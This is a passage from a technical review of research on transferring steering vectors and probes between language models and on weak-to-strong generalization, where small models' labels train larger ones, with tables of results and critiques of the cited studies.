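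Their explanation is that adding a token's output vector to the last hidden state raises that token's logit, and that a vector added at an earlier layer stays in the residual stream and can still reach the output. One of their vectors makes a model prefer a small reward now to a large one later. In the 3B model, the reverse of this vector lies near the output vectors for "wait" and "delay". The reverse of the 8B model's version, after mapping, lies near those for "Wait" and "waiting".

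Steering might then work only by making certain words more likely, with little involvement from the later layers. That can't fully explain the Llama results, because the models answered with a letter and the researchers shuffled the options. Making "wait" more likely doesn't favour A or B until the model connects the word to what the options mean.

The two smaller Llama models are pruned copies of the 8B, so they may have inherited its token geometry. The GPT-2 results are better evidence of convergence, but steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the fall in toxicity comes from disrupting the model. In Gemma 2, the token tables of different sizes were much less similar. Bello and colleagues still transferred vectors between Gemma 2 sizes with maps fitted to hidden states, so transfer doesn't seem to require similar token tables.

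### Response languages

Chen and colleagues tested 20 European languages on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They computed each vector from paired sentences in European Parliament proceedings, then counted how many responses to 163 prompts were in the target language. None of the prompts asked for a language other than English. After mapping a direction, they used the target model to recalculate how strong it should be, so only the direction came from the other model.

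| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 9B model's own French vector works far better on the 2B model than on the 9B. Nine consecutive languages in the published table, from French to Romanian, score 9% or less with the 9B's own vectors. This looks more like a fault in those runs, perhaps in the steering strength, than a property of the languages. In the other eleven languages, the 9B's own vectors average 54% and the transferred vectors average 18%.

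Vectors for common languages transferred better. Chen and colleagues fitted their map to mostly English web pages, so the map may transfer Czech vectors poorly even if both models represent Czech similarly. Fitting the map to text in all 20 languages would test this.

Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred even less well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the map's training text is again the cause, because these vectors came from the end of chat prompts, after special formatting tokens that don't occur on web pages. Some of the vectors also came from only about ten pairs of prompts.

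### Replacing the whole state

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to pass a small model's entire hidden state to a larger model. Pythia 160M and 410M read the same passage and a question that required combining several facts from it. A linear map converted the 160M model's states after layer 8 of 12 into states for layer 16 of 24 in the 410M model, which then wrote an answer. They trained the map on states scaled to length 1, and its predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the 410M model's real states.

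Their main measure is the share of 396 answers that contain the correct word or phrase.

| What the 410M model received | Answers containing the correct one |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the 160M model | 8.8% |
| Text written by the 160M model, in place of the passage | 8.3% |
| Mapped states, added at low strength | 9.3% |
| A blend, with a mixing weight of 0.30 | 4.9% |
| Mapped states instead of its own | 0.3% |
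| The same, corrected for length | 0.8% |
| Mapped states from the wrong questions | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the right length | 0.0% |
| Zeros | 0.3% |
| Its own states, reinserted | 8.8% |

Reinserting the receiving model's own states changed nothing, so the insertion procedure didn't cause the failure. The mapped states were about 80 times too short, with an average length of 0.85 against 68.7 for the receiver's own, but correcting their length barely helped. States from the right question produced only about one more correct answer in 396 than states from the wrong one. Despite the 97% similarity, the mapping evidently didn't preserve what the receiver needed to answer.

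The increase from 8.8% to 9.3% could easily be chance. It is also weak evidence about whether the information is useful, because the added vectors were at most about 1% as long as the receiver's own states. The smaller model was reading the same passage, so it had little information that the receiver couldn't work out itself.

Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this setting. They tested one pair of models, one task and one layer in each model, and didn't train the receiver to use mapped states. The receiver was also weak, answering only 35 questions correctly on its own. In Chen and colleagues' stitched Pythia models, replacement raised perplexity sharply but didn't fail completely. Perplexity averages over many easy tokens, while Zhang and Xin's questions require particular names and facts, so a similar loss of information could do far more harm in their test.

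### One direction or the whole state

The positive and negative results are compatible, because steering adds to the target model's own state instead of replacing it. A replacement state with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the correct one still has an error about 23% as long as the state, and this error passes to the later layers at every token of the prompt. A mapped steering vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.6 to the target's own, added at 10% of the state's length, moves the state by 6% of its length in the right direction and 8% in other directions. If the effect is too weak, researchers can increase the strength.

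Averaging over many examples also helps, because errors that vary from text to text partly cancel in a steering vector, whereas a replaced state contains all the errors for its own text.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shows that a steering vector can work even when it is built from rough reconstructions of a model's hidden states. One model describes a hidden state of Qwen3 1.7B in words, and another rebuilds the state from that description. On reasoning text, the rebuilt states captured only about 30% of the variance. Vitenko took 35 places in one solution where the model was about to express doubt about its work and edited the descriptions to predict an ordinary next step instead. Averaging the resulting changes in the rebuilt states gave a single direction. Steering the 1.7B model with it shortened solutions to school word problems by 46% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

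Vitenko then mapped the direction into larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235B parameters, and tuned its strength for each model. At every size, the direction reduced token use by 30–35% on 400 mathematics problems, but lowered accuracy by 3–7 points on harder competition problems, so it also suppresses checks that the models need. The small Qwen3 models learned to reason partly by distillation from larger ones, which may have made this transfer easier.

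Even a single direction loses some of its effectiveness when transferred between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests across model families, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, while transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vectors. The steering vector kept less than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROC can overstate how well the probes transfer, because it can stay close to 1 even when the classes become considerably less separated. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes still kept more in 9 of 12 comparisons. The maps between models were fitted on neutral text and fit truthfulness and sentiment texts less well, which probably explains some of the loss.

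### Reliability within a single model

A transferred vector can perform as well as the target model's own vector and still be useless. In Huang and colleagues' results, Llama 2's own sycophancy vector raised the score by less than one point, so a transferred vector that did nothing would have scored about the same.

Weak vectors like this are common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found that steering worked well for some and poorly for others. Earlier work that Braun cites found that the same vector can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and that steering could not change some behaviours at all. Bello and colleagues took their multiple-choice tasks from that earlier work, which is another reason to measure changes in the scores rather than the scores themselves.

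Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Mapping the vector perfectly between models wouldn't fix that. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the example prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so a mapped vector doesn't have to closely match the target model's own vector to work.

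Other steering methods are also unreliable across models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models with 1.5B to 70B parameters. One method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. On TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B, a model on which its inventors had reported success. It made no difference for Llama 3 8B or 70B, and lowered accuracy from 44% to 39% for Qwen2 72B.

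The other two methods condense a set of worked examples into a vector. One adds the vector to a hidden state, and the other replaces the hidden state with it. Their results also varied widely between model families and sizes, even though each vector came from the model it was steering. Steering a behaviour successfully in a small model therefore doesn't guarantee that the same behaviour can be steered in a larger one. Braun's two measures of reliability might help predict this, but Braun tested them on only one model.

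## Small models as teachers of large ones

To move a probe or steering vector between models, researchers have to describe both models' hidden states in common terms, using a map or anchors. Weak-to-strong training needs neither, because only labels pass from one model to the other.

Researchers first fine-tune the small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task. The teacher then labels new examples, and the large model, the student, trains on the teacher's labels. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its accuracy serves as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

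$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0%.

The labels don't show which 40% of them are wrong. The rule that fits them best is the teacher's own, so a student that reaches 70% accuracy has learned a rule that fits the labels less well but is closer to the truth. The most likely reason is that the student already represented the property after pretraining, and training on the labels only taught it which property to report. But the same result could occur if the teacher's errors were random, because they would average out over enough examples and even a network with no pretraining could beat its teacher. A student with little or no pretraining is therefore a useful control.

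### Language tasks, chess and chat replies

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used base models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Those models are long out of date, but the differences between tasks are still worth explaining.

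| Task | PGR | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, including sentiment and science questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles (finding the best move) | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more with teachers close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Stays low |

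Students often agreed with their teachers more than the teachers agreed with the correct labels, so they must have copied some errors, though larger students copied fewer. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the examples. Burns and colleagues also added a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when these contradict the teacher. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

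Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes on the student's final layer, using some of the language datasets. Before any fine-tuning, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When the student was first fine-tuned on the *teacher's* labels, new probes trained on correct labels averaged 78%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on the teacher's labels, even though some are wrong, makes the desired concept more linear. But probes often work best on layers well before the last, so fine-tuning may only have made information that a probe could already read from an earlier layer available in the final one. Probing the middle layers of the original student would help settle this.

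For the preference task, training the student on the reward data as plain text before giving it any labels raised PGR by roughly 10–20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. The text contained every conversation with every candidate reply, but not which reply people had preferred. Stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to about 30–40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels, so this isn't a usable method.

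The extra training on plain text added no preference labels, so the gain from it suggests that part of the original problem was how the student represented the replies. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, and the text itself could have shown the student what good replies look like.

A similar leak may have helped on science questions, since Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included questions like those in SciQ. As a check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach image models that had never seen a class label in pretraining. The students still did much better than AlexNet, so leaked labels can't explain every success.

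### Which of the teacher's errors the student copies

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) use both models' hidden states to explain how the large model learns from the small one. They assume that training fits only a linear layer on top of fixed hidden states. They divide each model's hidden states into main components, which are directions whose pattern in the training texts also holds for new texts, and a remainder that acts like noise.

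Let $y$ be the list of correct labels for $n$ training texts. From the inner products between texts, measured along the teacher's main components, one can compute an $n\times n$ matrix $P_w$. Multiplying $y$ by $P_w$ gives roughly the closest list of labels that the teacher can produce from those components, and $(I-P_w)y$ is what it misses. The matrix $P_s$ does the same for the student. The mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling's is then approximately

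$$\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl\|P_s(I-P_w)\,y\bigr\|^2$$

The student copies the teacher's errors when they come from something that the student's main components cover but the teacher's miss. As with CKA, the two models can have different widths.

In Xue and colleagues' example, the label $y$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student's main component is $y$ itself, and the teacher's is a mixture, $\sqrt{0.6}\,y+\sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is unrelated noise of the same variance. The teacher's best prediction is $0.6y+0.49\zeta$. Its mean squared error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from shrinking $y$ to $0.6y$ and 0.24 from the noise. The student learns to predict $0.6y$, so it copies the shrinkage but not the noise, and its error is 0.16. If the task were only to tell positive labels from negative ones, the teacher would be right about 78% of the time and the student would always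 be right.

During training, the student also fits the noise in the teacher's labels almost perfectly, using its many minor components, which have almost no effect on new texts.

A student that represents more features can do worse. Suppose $\zeta$ is the length of a reply, and the student's main components include both length and $y$. The student can then represent the teacher's whole error, so it copies all of it and ends with an error of 0.40. A small reward model that favours long replies could pass on this bias to a larger model for the same reason.

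Xue and colleagues turn the formula into a measure that needs no labels:

$$\bigl\|P_s(I-P_w)\bigr\|_{\mathrm{op}}$$

This is the most the combined matrix can stretch any list of labels. It is 0 if the teacher's main components cover everything the student's do. In the example it is 0.63, and squaring it gives an upper bound of 0.40 on the student's error, which is no better than the teacher's. The measure is therefore more useful for ranking teachers than for predicting the size of the error.

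They tested the measure with Qwen 7B as the student and 28 smaller language models as teachers, this time fine-tuning the whole student. Teachers with lower values produced students with fewer errors on SciQ, on Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative, and on Cosmos QA, which tests common sense about short stories. The reported rank correlations are strong, but they come from the best of nearly 100 settings for each dataset. A more cautious estimate is the correlation with the worst settings, which was still around 0.6 on all three. Among the smaller teachers, size was a poor predictor of the student's performance.

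Because the student was always the same model, the measure could vary only with the teacher, so it may partly just identify good teachers. Comparing it with each teacher's own accuracy would test that. The measure predicts the student's final performance, not how far the student surpasses its teacher. A teacher whose main components cover everything in the student's would get the best possible score but leave the student little to improve on.

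### Students at different stages of pretraining

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come close to testing an untrained student. They trained each of 154 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B, saved at different points in pretraining, on preference labels from a 1B model of the same family. They used two datasets, one comparing replies for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, each with 4,000 examples for the student.

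Early checkpoints did not beat their teachers. Later ones did, and accuracy eventually levelled off and fluctuated. For Pythia, about the first 15 checkpoints failed, but these cover only about 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens because EleutherAI saved checkpoints much more often at the start. With 4,000 examples, averaging out the teacher's random errors was evidently not enough, and the student needed some pretraining. Nakagi and colleagues saw multiple-choice accuracy jump at a similar point, between 1 and 10 billion tokens, in other 7B models, although the tasks are quite different.

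Yao and colleagues tested whether success depends on linearly readable concepts by training probes with correct labels on each checkpoint's final layer. The table compares how much of the variation in the students' accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints is explained by these probes and by the checkpoints' ordinary evaluation loss.

| Student and data | Explained by probe accuracy | Explained by evaluation loss |
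|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 66% | 37% |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 90% | 26% |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 44% | 45% |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 56% | 35% |

The probe is substantially more predictive than loss for Pythia, but the advantage Yao and colleagues claim is less clear for OLMo, where loss does as well on helpfulness and has the stronger rank correlation on harmlessness.

A more serious problem is that the main text describes the students as frozen models with a trained linear layer on top, while the appendix describes fine-tuning. If the students were frozen, each was a linear probe trained on the teacher's labels instead of correct ones, so the two accuracies would be bound to rise together. Even with full fine-tuning, both could rise simply because the checkpoints improve in many ways at once.

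Their theory explains why a student might need pretraining. The student has to find one direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and pretraining gives it a better starting direction than a random one. A random direction has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the right one, or 0.016 for a width of 4,096. For sufficiently hard tasks, training can't amplify such a weak signal, even with correct labels.

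In one simulation, the teacher's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the correct direction. A student that started at 0.1 never surpassed the teacher, while students that started at 0.7 or more did. Those students were already closer to the correct direction than the teacher was, so their lead came from pretraining rather than from the labels. In another simulation, a student that started further from the correct direction than its teacher also surpassed the teacher, provided the learning rate was in the right range.

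*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes a simplified reward model in which pretraining has narrowed the student's search to a subspace of $s$ dimensions, and the teacher's labels identify the right direction within it. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and doesn't depend on the full width. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that labels pick out something the student already encodes, though the only experiments are on synthetic data. The proof also requires nearly all the training examples to come from the right subspace, so the result depends on which examples are used as well as on the teacher's labels.

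### Preference data from a different source

A student might beat its teacher by learning people's general preferences or only those recorded in one dataset. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others, using three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. Llama 3.2 1B taught Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B taught Qwen3 8B.

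The table gives the average gain over the teacher, in percentage points, for ordinary weak-to-strong training and for a version that penalizes changes to the student's hidden states. For each token of a reply, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the student's final-layer state and that of a frozen copy of the original model.

| Student and data | Ordinary, same dataset | Ordinary, other datasets | With penalty, same dataset | With penalty, other datasets |
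|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, helpfulness | −1.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3, harmlessness | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Ordinary students still outperform their teachers on unfamiliar datasets, and in three of the four rows their lead is larger there than on the familiar one. The poor transfer that Le and colleagues stress lies in how far the students fall below the ceiling. They fell short by an average of 1.0 point on the familiar dataset and 6.4 points on the others.

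Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.4 points to the teacher's labels, so a student trained on correct labels from the same source would still have fallen about 5.2 points short. Most of the shortfall comes from differences in the datasets' prompts, reply styles and annotators.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is almost useless in this experiment because the ceiling is often barely above the teacher. When Qwen3 trained on one harmlessness dataset, the student beat the teacher by 0.82 points, but the ceiling was only about 0.08 points above the teacher, which gives a PGR of about 1,000%. The difference in accuracy between student and teacher is more informative.

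Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student's hidden states towards features of one dataset. The benefit of the hidden-state penalty fits this explanation, but other ways of limiting training also helped. With Llama trained on one helpfulness dataset, a penalty on changes to the weights raised the gain on one new dataset from 4.8 to 9.0 points, while the hidden-state penalty raised it to 7.9. On the other new dataset, the gain was 8.2 points with the hidden-state penalty and 4.2 with the weight penalty. Stopping early also helped on both. Part of the benefit may therefore come from limiting training in any form, and Le and colleagues don't claim that changes in the hidden states are the only cause.

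The choice of models makes these results hard to compare with Burns and colleagues' 10%. The Llama models were chat versions, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, so the student's earlier training had included this kind of judgement. The Llama teacher was also a pruned copy of its student, so its errors may be unusually easy for the student to copy.

### Sentiment, science and preferences compared

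In sentiment classification, a small teacher can be almost as accurate as a large model, which leaves little performance gap to recover. Di Palma and colleagues' best last-token probes for film reviews were only 1.8 percentage points more accurate on Llama 3.1 8B than on Llama 3.2 1B. If the 1B probe were the teacher and the 8B probe the ceiling, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 50% would mean classifying about 16 more of the 1,821 reviews correctly than the teacher did. With differences this small, a high or low PGR could easily be due to chance.

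Science questions give the student more room to improve on its teacher, because a large model knows facts that a small one doesn't. Even when many of the teacher's labels are wrong, they can show that the task is to mark true answers, and the student can then use its own knowledge. Bakker and Louizos saw something similar when their probe from a 1B model worked far better on a 70B model than on the 1B model. The largest models may hardly need labels. Burns and colleagues found that, on many of their language tasks, a few correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning.

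Preference labels are noisier, but noise in the *test* labels can't explain the low PGR. Reversing a quarter of them at random changes scores of 60%, 70% and 80% to 55%, 60% and 65%, and the PGR is still 50%. Noise brings the three scores closer together, which makes PGR less reliable but not systematically lower.

The same reasoning applies to task difficulty. A hard task lowers the ceiling, but the student could still recover most of the remaining gap. A PGR of 10% must therefore come from something that lowers the student's performance more than it lowers the ceiling.

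This effect would occur if the student could easily copy the teacher's errors, or if it didn't represent the quality of a reply prominently enough for weak labels to pick it out. Xue and colleagues' theory covers the first case, and the gain from plain text supports the second. Noise in the human labels used for training could also matter, because it affects the teacher and the ceiling by different amounts.

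One could distinguish these explanations by randomly flipping correct labels until their error rate matches the teacher's. If students learned much better from these labels than from the teacher's, the problem would be which errors the teacher makes rather than how many. Burns and colleagues' first experiments with artificial errors suggest this, since students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.
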